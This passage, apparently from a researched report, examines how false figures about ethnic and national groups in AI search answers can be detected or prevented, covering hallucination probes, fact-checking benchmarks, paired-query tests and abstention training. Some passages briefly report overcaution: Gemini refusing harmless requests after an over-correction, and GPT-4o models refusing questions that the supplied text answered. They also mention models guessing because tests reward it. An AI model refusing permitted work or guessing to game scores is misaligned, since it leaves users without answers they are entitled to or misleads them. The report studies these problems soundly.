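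The simplest classifier, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) sets out, multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

P(hallucinated) = σ(w·u)

In this formula, u is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Each label covers a whole answer, so the classifier doesn't show which figure is wrong.

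*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows the detectors' AUROC results averaged over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots.

| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Answering from retrieved pages | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
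| Summarising | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| School mathematics | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

SAPLMA did best or tied for best on every task in the table, but Li and colleagues trained it on examples from the same dataset they tested it on. This gave it an advantage over the other two methods, which need no training. Several other detectors that read a model's hidden states did worse than SelfCheckGPT, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee good results.

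A company that wants to detect invented statistics about groups would probably have to train its classifier on other subjects, since few labelled examples exist. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. *HACK* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, a loss of less than 5% when the researchers moved a classifier between styles of prompt. However, changing the style of prompt is a smaller shift than changing the subject from trivia to crime rates.

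A classifier can also learn a shortcut that doesn't work on other data. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that a popular benchmark, HaluEval, puts the correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt, so a detector can do well by comparing words. In one of Pawar and colleagues' datasets, answer length was the strongest clue to a hallucination.

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of ChatGPT or Gemini, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) passes the finished answer through a second model whose hidden states can be read, and uses those instead. The method scored lowest on summaries, at 0.77 to 0.84. The researchers tested it only in English and make no claim about specialised subjects such as medicine or law.

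The mathematics results are the closest evidence on whether classifiers work for numbers, but they are of limited use here. A school mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, while a crime rate has to come from the model's training data or an outside source. A classifier that detects faulty arithmetic might therefore miss a false crime rate.

### Why numbers are hard to check

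A wrong figure can look more like the right one than another correct figure does. Suppose a checker has the invented town's 2019 police table, which lists 100 offenders among group A's 10,000 residents and 450 among group B's 90,000.

| Claim | Does the table support it? | What could mislead the checker |
|---|---|---|
| "10 in every 1,000 members of group A offended in 2019" | Yes | The table uses a different unit |
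| "Nearly a fifth of offenders in 2019 were from group A" | Yes | 18.2% appears only after a calculation and rounding |
| "1.1% of group A offended in 2019" | No | The figure is a near-miss |
| "0.5% of group A offended in 2019" | No | This is group B's rate |
| "1% of group A offended in 2021" | No | The rate is for another year |
| "18% of group A offended in 2019" | No | 18% is the group's share of offenders |

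Real models make similar mistakes. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity and found that a third contradicted a Wikipedia sentence in a single detail, such as a name, number or date. One claim had a fighter becoming an American citizen in November 2023 instead of 2020. In Pawar and colleagues' finance test, a model answered "December 15, 2021" when the right year was 2022.

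Sampling can raise false alarms for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. Their program counted these as different meanings and treated the model as uncertain, although all three answers were right. "1%" and "10 in every 1,000" could cause the same problem.

Better instructions can help a claim checker. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the checker to accept a claim only if the source gives the same entity, relation, value and period, and both affirm or both deny the statement. These criteria should catch the wrong year and group B's rate. To catch the 18%, the checker also has to detect the swapped denominator.

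### How false alarms outnumber real errors

A detector that is right 90% of the time can still produce many false alarms, because most claims are supported. Suppose 110 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the share Xu and colleagues found, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of the unsupported claims and 90% of the supported ones. It would flag 99 unsupported claims and 89 supported ones, so only 53% of its 188 flags would be correct.

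The share of flags that are correct falls further as models improve. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 3,135 prompts about politics and current events from four models with web search. Its software classified 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims as false and 0.85% of GPT-5.5's. Of the GPT-3 sentences that Manakul and colleagues used, 73% contained an error. The table applies the same imaginary detector to all these rates.

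| Bad statements | Flags per 1,000 | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (GPT-3, SelfCheckGPT) | 684 | 657 | 96% |
| 11% (AI Overviews) | 188 | 99 | 53% |
| 4.3% (Claude Opus 4.7, NewsBench) | 134 | 39 | 29% |
| 0.85% (GPT-5.5, NewsBench) | 107 | 8 | 7% |

A detector that looked excellent on GPT-3 would be wrong about 93% of the claims it flagged in GPT-5.5's answers. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

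Such a detector can still save work. A reviewer who checked only the 188 flagged claims from AI Overviews would find 99 of the 110 bad ones without reading the other 812. But if a search engine automatically removed every flagged claim, it would delete almost as many sound statements as bad ones. Some of the sound statements could be accurate statistics about minorities.

A company can also make a detector stricter. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good claims instead of 10%, 99 of its 108 flags would be correct. In practice, a stricter setting usually misses more bad claims. Pawar and colleagues found that which method worked best often depended on how many false alarms they allowed. On financial summaries, raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% caught few additional errors.

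### Language models as judges

Most claim checkers leave the final verdict to a language model, which also makes mistakes. Wilde and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, gave it web access and compared it with professional fact-checkers on about 300 claims. Its F1 score was 0.69 out of 1. The published results imply that it rejected about a quarter of the claims the fact-checkers accepted, and accepted about a quarter of those they rejected.

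These claims must have been unusually difficult, since the same judge rejected only 0.85% to 4.3% of each model's claims. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with an agreement score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

Some of the judge's apparent errors were defensible. The experts had instructions to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

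A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of its instructions. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of long factual answers. Its agreement with the correct labels rose from 63% to 78% when the researchers changed both the prompt and the way they extracted its verdict. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a change this large is a reason to retest a judge whenever its instructions change.

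Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge of which answers were hallucinations, so its mistakes affect every result in their comparison of detectors.

*HalluScan* (2026) warns that a model used to judge another model's answers can hallucinate too. This is most serious when both models were trained on the same web pages, because they may have learned the same false figures.

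## Checking figures that have a source: official data, paired queries and readers

A claim checker will pass a false figure if the cited page contains it. A second language model may pass it too, if both models learned it from the same websites. Catching such an error requires data from another source, such as a statistical office. Unequal treatment of groups is hard to see in a single answer, so testers have to compare answers about different groups.

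### Turning a claim into a table lookup

Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics*, describe a program that checks claims about countries against statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It handles the sentence "Japan has the 2nd highest life expectancy" in four steps:

1. It classifies the sentence as a claim about rank and picks out the item (Japan), the rank (second) and the quantity (life expectancy).
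2. It compares the quantity with the names and descriptions of 434 tables and keeps the five closest matches.
3. GPT-4o writes code that looks up the answer in those tables. They average almost 600,000 rows each, too many for a language model to read.
4. A language model compares the result with the sentence and gives a verdict.

Japan ranks first in the OECD data, so the sentence is wrong. Devasier and colleagues think a good checker should still call it true or mostly true, because Japanese life expectancy is exceptionally high. An equally lenient checker might accept a claim that group A has the highest burglary rate when it has the second-highest.

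The lookup can also repeat the error it is checking for. To check "18% of group A offended in 2019", the code has to divide the number of offenders in group A by group A's population. If the model misreads the claim and divides by the town's total number of offenders, it confirms a false statement. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) generated test claims from the same OECD tables but left out ratios, the type of figure used for crime and poverty rates, because a program could not easily pick out interesting and unambiguous ones.

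The final comparison also needs rules. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026), the checker must accept 4.8 as "5" and answer "not enough info" rather than "refute" when the table lacks the necessary data. It also must not reject a supported main claim because the table can't confirm a side remark. Under that rule, "group A offends at twice the rate of group B because of its culture" could pass, since the police table supports the rate and contains nothing about culture.

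Many models have trouble recognising when a database can't settle a claim. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about 80 real databases, on subjects from crime to school enrolment. They had to decide whether the data supported each claim, contradicted it or did not contain enough information. More than half of the models were right less than 55% of the time. A program that always chose "not enough information" would be right on about 45% of the full set of claims.

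One of those undecidable claims was that most families in a small Californian town choose homeschooling, which the schools database doesn't cover. Explanations of a group's crime rate are often undecidable in the same way. A checker that rarely marks claims as undecidable will approve or reject these explanations without evidence.

### Scores on real numerical claims

*QuanTemp* (Venktesh V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 numerical claims that 45 fact-checking organisations had judged. It sorts the verdicts into True, False and Conflicting (partly true). As evidence, it provides 423,320 extracts from web pages, and it excludes fact-checking sites so that a program cannot copy the verdict.

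One claim was that US families making $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more in tax under a Republican plan. The figure is real, but it applied to only 8 million households, about 6.5% of those in the lower three-fifths of incomes, and the claim distorts it by applying it to the whole group.

Researchers score the programs by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each of the three verdicts, so partly true claims count as much as false ones even though there are fewer of them. The annual CheckThat! competition has used numerical claims since 2025. Venktesh V, Setty and colleagues (2025) report that year's results in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*.

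In 2026 the organisers changed the task so that entrants receive several lines of reasoning about each claim, all written by a language model. Their programs have to rank these and choose a verdict (CheckThat! Lab, *Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*). *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes one entry.

| Test | Program | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp, 2024 | Always answers "False" | 24.2 |
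| QuanTemp, 2024 | Best, using retrieved web pages | 58.3 |
| QuanTemp, 2024 | Best, using the fact-checkers' own explanations | 62.9 |
| CheckThat! 2025, English | Best of ten teams | 59.5 |
| CheckThat! 2025, Spanish | Best of four teams | 50.3 |
| CheckThat! 2025, Arabic | Best of four teams | 96.2 |
| CheckThat! 2026, English | Sinha and Shrestha's entry | 59.0 |

The Arabic score is high partly because every Arabic claim was either true or false. In English, only one of the ten teams in 2025 beat the best program from 2024, and its lead could be due to chance. The leading models of late 2026 might do better, since most teams used far smaller ones.

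Partly true claims are the main difficulty. Sinha and Shrestha's program scored 89 on false claims, 72 on true ones and only 13 on partly true ones. (These average 58.0, a point below the overall score they report.) They say the program judged each proposed verdict using only the claim and the verdict, so it may have learned what false claims usually sound like instead of checking the numbers. The score of 13 is the most relevant here because a distorted group statistic usually contains a real figure.

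Comparisons, such as one group's rate being 20 times another's, were the hardest type of claim in QuanTemp. Splitting a claim into parts seems to help a program find evidence but not weigh it. A program that searched with the original wording scored 41 on comparisons, and breaking the claim into several questions before searching raised this to 54. But when Sinha and Shrestha split claims when judging them, their overall score fell from 59.0 to 55.8.

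Models also make mistakes when they have the right evidence. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, Venktesh V and colleagues (2025) found that in about 34 of 100 sampled claims, the model abandoned a correct line of reasoning after misinterpreting some of the evidence. One claim was that Kenyans abroad had sent home more than 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that amount and another gave $3,718 million, which is about the same, but the model treated the two figures as conflicting.

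Asking Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, about each claim ten times and taking the most common verdict raised its score only from 44.8 to 46.2. Training a second model to choose the best of the ten lines of reasoning raised it to 53.9. For one claim, the second model picked the only one of the ten attempts that reached the right verdict.

A program trained on these claims might label too many true claims in ordinary answers as false. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, and 58% of those in QuanTemp are false, whereas most claims in AI-generated answers are supported.

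### Rating the publisher

No statistical office publishes average IQ by country, so a checker can't look up Sierra Leone's figure in official data. It has to judge the source instead, and the quickest way is to use a rating of the website.

Such ratings are coarse because they apply to a whole website. Xu and colleagues found that in Google's AI Overviews, the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the overviews' claims matched the cited pages. A search engine that cited only highly rated sites would still misstate some of what they publish, as Google did when it used a historian's account of a false rumour to call Barack Obama a Muslim. Almost 30% of the sites that overviews cited did not appear in the ordinary first-page results, so readers can't assume Google ranked them highly.

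Ratings can also reflect the political views of the people who make them. Some US conservatives accuse NewsGuard, which rates news sites, of marking down right-leaning outlets. The same problem could affect an audit of AI search. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited more right-leaning and centrist sources, and fewer left-leaning ones, than ordinary search did. They took both the political labels and the credibility grades from Media Bias/Fact Check. If its editors graded right-leaning sites too harshly, a shift towards those sites would look like a fall in credibility.

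Some evidence weighs against this objection. In 2023 Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings of news sites and found that the ratings largely agreed. Xu and colleagues used a scale that combines those sets. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake-news sites, though the gap was smaller among Republicans. One editor's prejudice can't explain this agreement, but professional raters might still share an outlook.

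When a dataset is disputed, a checker can cite its specific faults instead of relying on anyone's rating of it. For example, readers of any political view can confirm that Richard Lynn's IQ figure for Angola is based on 19 people.

### Retractions and the standing of Lynn's work

A retraction is a notice that readers should no longer rely on a particular paper. It is more precise than a site rating and usually comes with reasons. In 2020 the journal *Psychological Science* retracted a study of religion, IQ and violent crime at its authors' request, after critics objected to its national IQ figures, which came from Lynn's work. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Elsevier, which publishes the journal *Intelligence*, was reviewing Lynn's papers, though a review does not by itself change a paper's status.

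Retracting those papers would not remove the figures that Google repeated. The 2019 dataset that contains them was published as a book by an institute that Lynn ran, and other websites have copied the figures. A program that searched for retraction notices would probably find none for a book or a table on a website.

Language models may also fail to mention retractions. In a study reported in 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or otherwise called into question, but none of the assessments mentioned a retraction or a serious error. The study used GPT-4o-mini, which is now out of date.

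Corrections are easy to miss because they often appear in a separate document. For example, the Supreme Court opinion still contains the false claim about Black newborns' survival, while the correction is in the lawyer's letter. A checker that opened only the opinion would not see the correction.

### Paired queries

In a paired-query test, testers ask the same question with only the group's name changed, as journalists did with Google's answers about being alone with people of various nationalities. Testers need to ask about each group many times, because a contrasting pair of answers can occur by chance. They also need to choose the groups and wordings before they see any results, and start each question in a new session.

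The number of repeats depends on the size of the difference. Suppose a safety warning appears in a share p₁ of answers about group A and p₂ of answers about group B. The number of answers needed for each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives testers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

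| Warnings for group A | Warnings for group B | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 30% | 10% | 59 |
| 20% | 10% | 196 |
| 15% | 10% | 683 |

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If testers compared 45 nationalities with a reference group at the 5% level, they would expect about two significant differences even if the system treated everyone alike. They can check suspicious differences by repeating those comparisons with new answers. Repeating one question doesn't show how the system responds to other wordings, so a test also needs several wordings of each question.

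For factual questions, the testers also have to know the true figures. In the invented town, 1% of group A and 0.5% of group B offended.

| Answer about group A | Answer about group B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "1% offended" | "0.5% offended" | The answers differ, and both are right |
| "1% offended" | "1% offended" | The answers match, but group B's rate is wrong |
| "1% offended" | "99.5% did not offend" | Both are right, but the wording favours group B |
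| "2% offended" | "1% offended" | Both are wrong, at twice the true rate |

A test that looked only for differences would flag the correct pair of answers and pass the identical pair. A better test measures how far each answer is from the truth and then compares the errors. The tester must still choose between absolute and relative error. If both answers are double the true rates, the absolute error is 1 percentage point for group A and half a point for group B, but the relative error is the same.

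True differences between groups justify some differences in wording. Sickle-cell disease is much more common among people of African descent, so a medical answer might reasonably mention it to a Nigerian patient but not a Norwegian one. Whether a difference justifies a warning is a matter of judgment. In the invented town, the gap between 1% and 0.5% is a poor reason to give the emergency number for only one group.

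A paired-query test misses errors that affect every group in the same way. If a search engine answered every question about national IQ from Lynn's dataset, it would pass the test because it would treat all countries consistently.

### Judges that disagree about bias

A large test can produce more answers than people have time to read, so researchers often use a language model to grade them. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the measured bias can depend on which model grades the answers. They wrote mental-health questions from imaginary patients who differed in race, gender, medical history and writing style. Three small models produced 29,256 answers. Three models then judged whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a doctor, or get tests or see a specialist.

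They measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one says yes. The score is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The average was 0.118, whereas researchers commonly require at least 0.6 from human judges.

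| Judges | Advice to manage at home: agreement, κ | Advice to get tests or see a specialist: agreement, κ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31%, 0.00 | 98%, 0.00 |
| Llama and Qwen | 25%, 0.00 | 96%, 0.00 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79%, 0.48 | 96%, 0.38 |

Two judges can agree on 98% of answers and still have a kappa of 0. If one judge never finds advice to see a specialist and the other finds it in 2% of answers, they agree on the remaining 98%, which is exactly the rate expected by chance.

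The choice of judge could reverse a result. By OLMo's grades, patients who wrote with little detail got more advice to see a doctor than patients who wrote carefully, but by Qwen's grades of the same answers, they got less. Both differences were statistically significant. The advice did not differ significantly by the patient's race or gender. Differences in factual errors and omissions were significant only for some combinations of answering model and judge.

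All of these models are small and dated, and better judges would probably agree more often. Liu and colleagues also removed answers that were too similar before grading, which discarded many cases in which a patient's details made no difference. We therefore can't tell from their results how often race changes an answer. They recommend using several judges and publishing how well the judges agree. Testers who study group statistics can avoid part of the problem by comparing the numbers in the answers directly and using judges only for tone.

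### Whether readers notice

Readers could catch some errors by opening the cited pages, but few do. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users did not report being more satisfied.

The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in a 2025 analysis of Americans' browsing. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Part of that gap may exist because the questions that produce summaries differ from those that don't, a problem that a randomised trial avoids. When a summary appeared, users clicked a link inside it in about 1% of visits. At that rate, if 1,000 people saw an overview that misreported "18% of offenders" as "18% of group A", about ten would open a cited page.

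Readers trust an answer more when it has links, even if they don't open them. In a large randomised experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, adding references to AI search results increased people's trust in the results, even when the references were wrong or invented. The increase was larger among people with less education and those who did not work in technology. A false group statistic with a link may therefore be more convincing than the same statistic without one.

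Highlighting the system's uncertainty has mixed effects. In their paper on the trust experiment, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral report that it made people less willing to trust an answer, whether the stated confidence was high or low. Aral and colleagues also cite other randomised experiments, in which people using AI search finished in half the time taken by people using ordinary search. They were about as accurate when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Highlighting uncertainty reduced this overreliance. The results are compatible, because people who trust answers less in general will accept fewer wrong ones but also reject some right ones.

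Precise figures may add to the effect. *QuanTemp* and both CheckThat! papers mention a "numeric-truth effect", in which a statement seems more credible if it contains numbers, but all three rely on one 2009 doctoral thesis about product claims. In a 2014 study, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that its source is confident. An average IQ of 45.07 could seem more credible for this reason, since the two decimal places suggest careful measurement.

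Readers are also bad at noticing a swapped denominator. In 1982 the physician David Eddy described asking doctors how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive scan. In his example, 1% of women like her had cancer, and the scan detected 79% of cancers but gave a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, but roughly 95 out of 100 doctors put it near 75%, apparently confusing the chance of cancer given a positive scan with the chance of a positive scan given cancer. Readers make the same mistake when they confuse the share of offenders who belong to group A with the share of group A who offend.

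### Which method catches which error

None of the methods in the table has been tested on a large scale with statistics about racial or national groups, so the evidence for them comes from other topics.

| Kind of error | Best available check | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Compare the claim with the cited pages | Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 labels from Xu and colleagues' checker | Inventions that happen to match a number on the page |
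| Invented figure, no pages cited | Ask repeatedly and measure semantic entropy | Worked fairly well on older models, but no better than chance on GPT-5.4's financial facts | An invention that the model repeats every time |
| Source error | Look up official data, or trace the figure to its origin | Macro-F1 of about 60 on real numerical claims in English | Subjects without official data, such as national IQ |
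| Distortion | Compare group, denominator, date and strength with the original table | F1 of 13 on partly true claims for Sinha and Shrestha's program | Details that the checker misreads in the same way as the answer |
| Unsupported causal explanation | Ask whether the data can settle the claim at all | Most models did poorly on Theologitis and colleagues' databases | Explanations that the checker treats as side remarks |
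| Generalisation from group to individual | Repeat paired queries, with several judges | Facta found the same warning for only some nationalities; Liu and colleagues found that judges disagree | Generalisations that the system makes about every group |

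## Trials of ways to prevent or withhold false claims about groups

Detection software checks answers after a model has written them. Companies can also act earlier by connecting the model to official data, training it to respond "I don't know", filtering the pages it uses, warning it about stereotypes or showing no answer. Most of these methods prevent errors partly by reducing the number of answers.

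### Answering from official databases

The most direct way to avoid an invented statistic is to take the number from a statistical office. Google tried this in 2024 with DataGemma, a set of small models connected to Data Commons, Google's free collection of more than 250 billion data points from census bureaus, health agencies, the United Nations and other public bodies. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs.

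In one design, the model looks up each figure as it writes. The researchers collected about 400 answers that contained statistics, had a stronger model insert a plain-language question beside every number, and corrected the questions by hand. They then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. When a trained model writes California's unemployment rate, it also writes a question about that rate. A separate program picks out the quantity, the place and any comparison from the question, then searches a database. The reader sees the model's number beside the database's.

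| Result | Smaller model (366 figures) | Larger model (114 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Database figure right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database was far more reliable than the models' memory, but about four in ten of its figures were wrong or irrelevant. The smaller model was right where the database was not in 3% of cases, and the larger model in 7% (the second row minus the third), so a system that always used the database's figure would introduce a few new errors.

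Most of the database's errors happened because it lacked the exact figure and returned a related one. For example, a question about burglary in one ethnic group might return the burglary rate for the whole city.

Most look-ups failed, mainly because Data Commons did not have the data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that 23–24% of look-ups returned a figure, but their own counts give 46% (366 of 793) and 28% (114 of 407).

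The other design fetches tables before the model starts its answer. A small model turns the user's question into several simpler ones, and a program retrieves a table for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, then answers the original question with the tables in its input. This is expensive because the tables brought the average input to 38,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Almost 99% of the figures in these answers matched the tables. Without the tables, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave only 28 figures in reply to the same 101 questions, and 39% of those were right. But the 99% measures only whether the figures matched the table, so a figure copied correctly from the wrong table would still count as a match. Only 24–29% of the questions got an answer that used figures from Data Commons.

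The model was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the figures. Between 24% and 28% of its conclusions were false or went beyond the data. For example, it took a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals and families. Drawing a conclusion about a group's culture from its crime rate is the same mistake.

People who compared the answers usually preferred the DataGemma versions. The researchers suspect this was partly because people like to see statistics, and training had made the look-up models produce more of them. A company that relied on such ratings could end up with a model that states more figures, including more wrong ones. The test was small, and the project team wrote the questions and did most of the grading.

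In September 2025 Google opened Data Commons to other models through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A model no longer needs special training to use the database, and current models would probably write better queries than DataGemma did. But they still can't retrieve figures that nobody has collected. For instance, French law largely prevents officials from recording ethnicity, so France has no official crime rate for Roma people.

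### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Developers can apply this idea to training by choosing rewards that discourage guesses likely to be wrong. In 2025 Zhepei Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so that guessing scored better than abstaining, on average, only when the guess had more than a 50% chance of being right. They reported about 29% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reward-based training, which scores wrong answers and abstentions the same.

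Training can also make models worse at withholding answers. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. Models trained to reason step by step were on average 24% worse at abstaining. Developers usually train reasoning on problems that have a solution, which may lead models to treat every question as answerable.

A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged and tell it to abstain when it lacks evidence. In Hintsanen's 2026 experiment, three older OpenAI models gave unsupported answers to 30–50% of 50 questions without this instruction. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to 6%. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each refused to answer one of the ten questions that the supplied text did answer.

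Hintsanen's automatic filter for unstable answers doesn't rely on the model's own judgment. It gives each answer three scores from 0 to 1: agreement among three attempts (A), stability when someone rewords the question (P), and overlap with the supplied text (C). It blocks the answer if S is above 0.55:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The formula helps explain why the filter missed most answers in which a model picked one of two contradictory sources. The lowest scores Hintsanen reports for those answers are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, and even an answer with all three of these scores would have an S of 0.54, just under the limit. If a model repeated "18% of group A" from a careless blog post, the post would raise the third score. Combining the filter with the instruction cut unsupported answers to 0–4%, but the unnecessary refusals remained.

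Abstention also affects groups unequally. Fewer published figures exist for small minorities, so a model that abstained correctly would say "I don't know" about them more often. Those answers would be honest, but a paired-query test could wrongly flag them as unequal treatment, and someone who wanted the figure might find it on a less reliable website.

### Filtering the pages

Abstention training and databases don't stop a search engine from copying a false figure from a web page. In May 2024, Google tried to reduce such errors by limiting the use of satire and forum posts. These limits were among more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions.

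Google published no before-and-after test of the filters. It reported that its AI Overviews violated content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content and might not include a politely worded false crime rate. Google also said the overviews were about as accurate overall as featured snippets, the short extracts it already showed above search results, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

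The national IQ answers appeared five months after these changes. Richard Lynn's dataset is neither satire nor a forum post, so the new limits would not have caught it. A list of banned websites would have helped only if it included every site that had copied his figures.

Filters also remove useful pages. Google noted that forums are often a good source of first-hand information. Members of a small minority may have few other places to describe their experience. Google did not ban such sites altogether, and some of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected in 2026 still cited Reddit, Facebook and YouTube.

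### Withholding and correcting answers

A search engine can avoid a false AI-generated answer by showing only links. In 2024 Google said that it aimed not to show AI overviews for hard news, where facts change quickly, and that it had tightened its rules for health searches. Political searches still rarely produced an overview in the spring of 2026. But Google showed overviews for nearly all the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues tried in September, so its health rules did not ban them.

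No published trial shows whether people end up better informed when Google withholds an AI-generated answer. They still see the ordinary search results, which in a data void may lead to the same poor pages. Withholding the answer probably helps most when the ordinary results are sound and the model would have distorted them.

Google wrote in 2024 that it looks for changes that improve many searches, rather than only fixing them one at a time. Its record on claims about groups is mixed. In August 2026, for example, the safety warnings about some nationalities continued to appear in Italian after the first complaints, but not in English.

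A Munich court judgment, LG München I (2026), gives an unusually detailed history of a complaint to Google by two related publishing companies. In January 2026, the companies found that Google's overview connected them with scams. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They submitted the form, but a search on February 10 produced much the same text. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

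The overview eventually changed, and the new version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning. The judges were not satisfied, because there was no guarantee that the system would not repeat the old claims.

These companies had lawyers and knew exactly which text they objected to. A person who sees a false statistic about an ethnic group can send feedback, but may have no way to find out whether Google corrected it for anyone else.

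### Warning the model about stereotypes

Jeoung and colleagues, who measured how models exaggerate the differences between US political parties, also tested three ways to reduce the exaggeration. In the first, they began the question with a warning that explained how people come to exaggerate such differences, mentioned stereotypes, and told the model to answer with this in mind. In the second, they asked the model to give reasons. In the third, they showed the model its first answer and the same explanation, then asked it to revise that answer.

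They measured stereotyping with a score called κ (kappa), which is unrelated to the κ that measures agreement between judges. It starts with the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's responses:

κ = (how many times likelier the model makes that answer for Republicans than for Democrats) ÷ (share of Republicans who give it)

If the model makes an answer ten times as likely for Republicans, and 20% of Republicans give it, κ is 10/0.2 = 50. If the model makes it four times as likely, κ is 20. The table shows the results for policy positions. For comparison, voters' own answers scored 17.8.

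| Model | No remedy | Warning | Asked for reasons | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

The warning added a few sentences to the prompt and cut the four highest scores by 40% to 77%. Jeoung and colleagues treat the rise in Llama 3 8B's score as a worse result, but it brought the model closer to the voters' 17.8, and a score can be too low if the aim is an accurate picture of the parties.

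A lower κ also does not prove that the answers became more accurate. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B already had a lower κ than the voters without any remedy, yet both exaggerated the differences between the parties' average positions according to the kernel-of-truth formula. The results differ because κ depends on one distinctive answer, while the formula depends on averages.

The test covered only political parties. A warning against exaggeration should help if a model overstates a racial difference, but it could increase the error if the model already understates one. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire in this way. One method, which asks a model to correct itself on moral grounds, could make it deny a factual difference between groups.

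### When a correction goes too far

The best-known example of over-correction came in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for images of German soldiers from 1943 and it drew some of them as Black or Asian. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

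These pictures contained no numbers, but they gave a false impression of who served in the German army. Companies now face complaints both that their systems stereotype groups and that the systems hide true differences between groups. The same conflict arises whenever someone asks for crime rates, test scores or disease rates by race.

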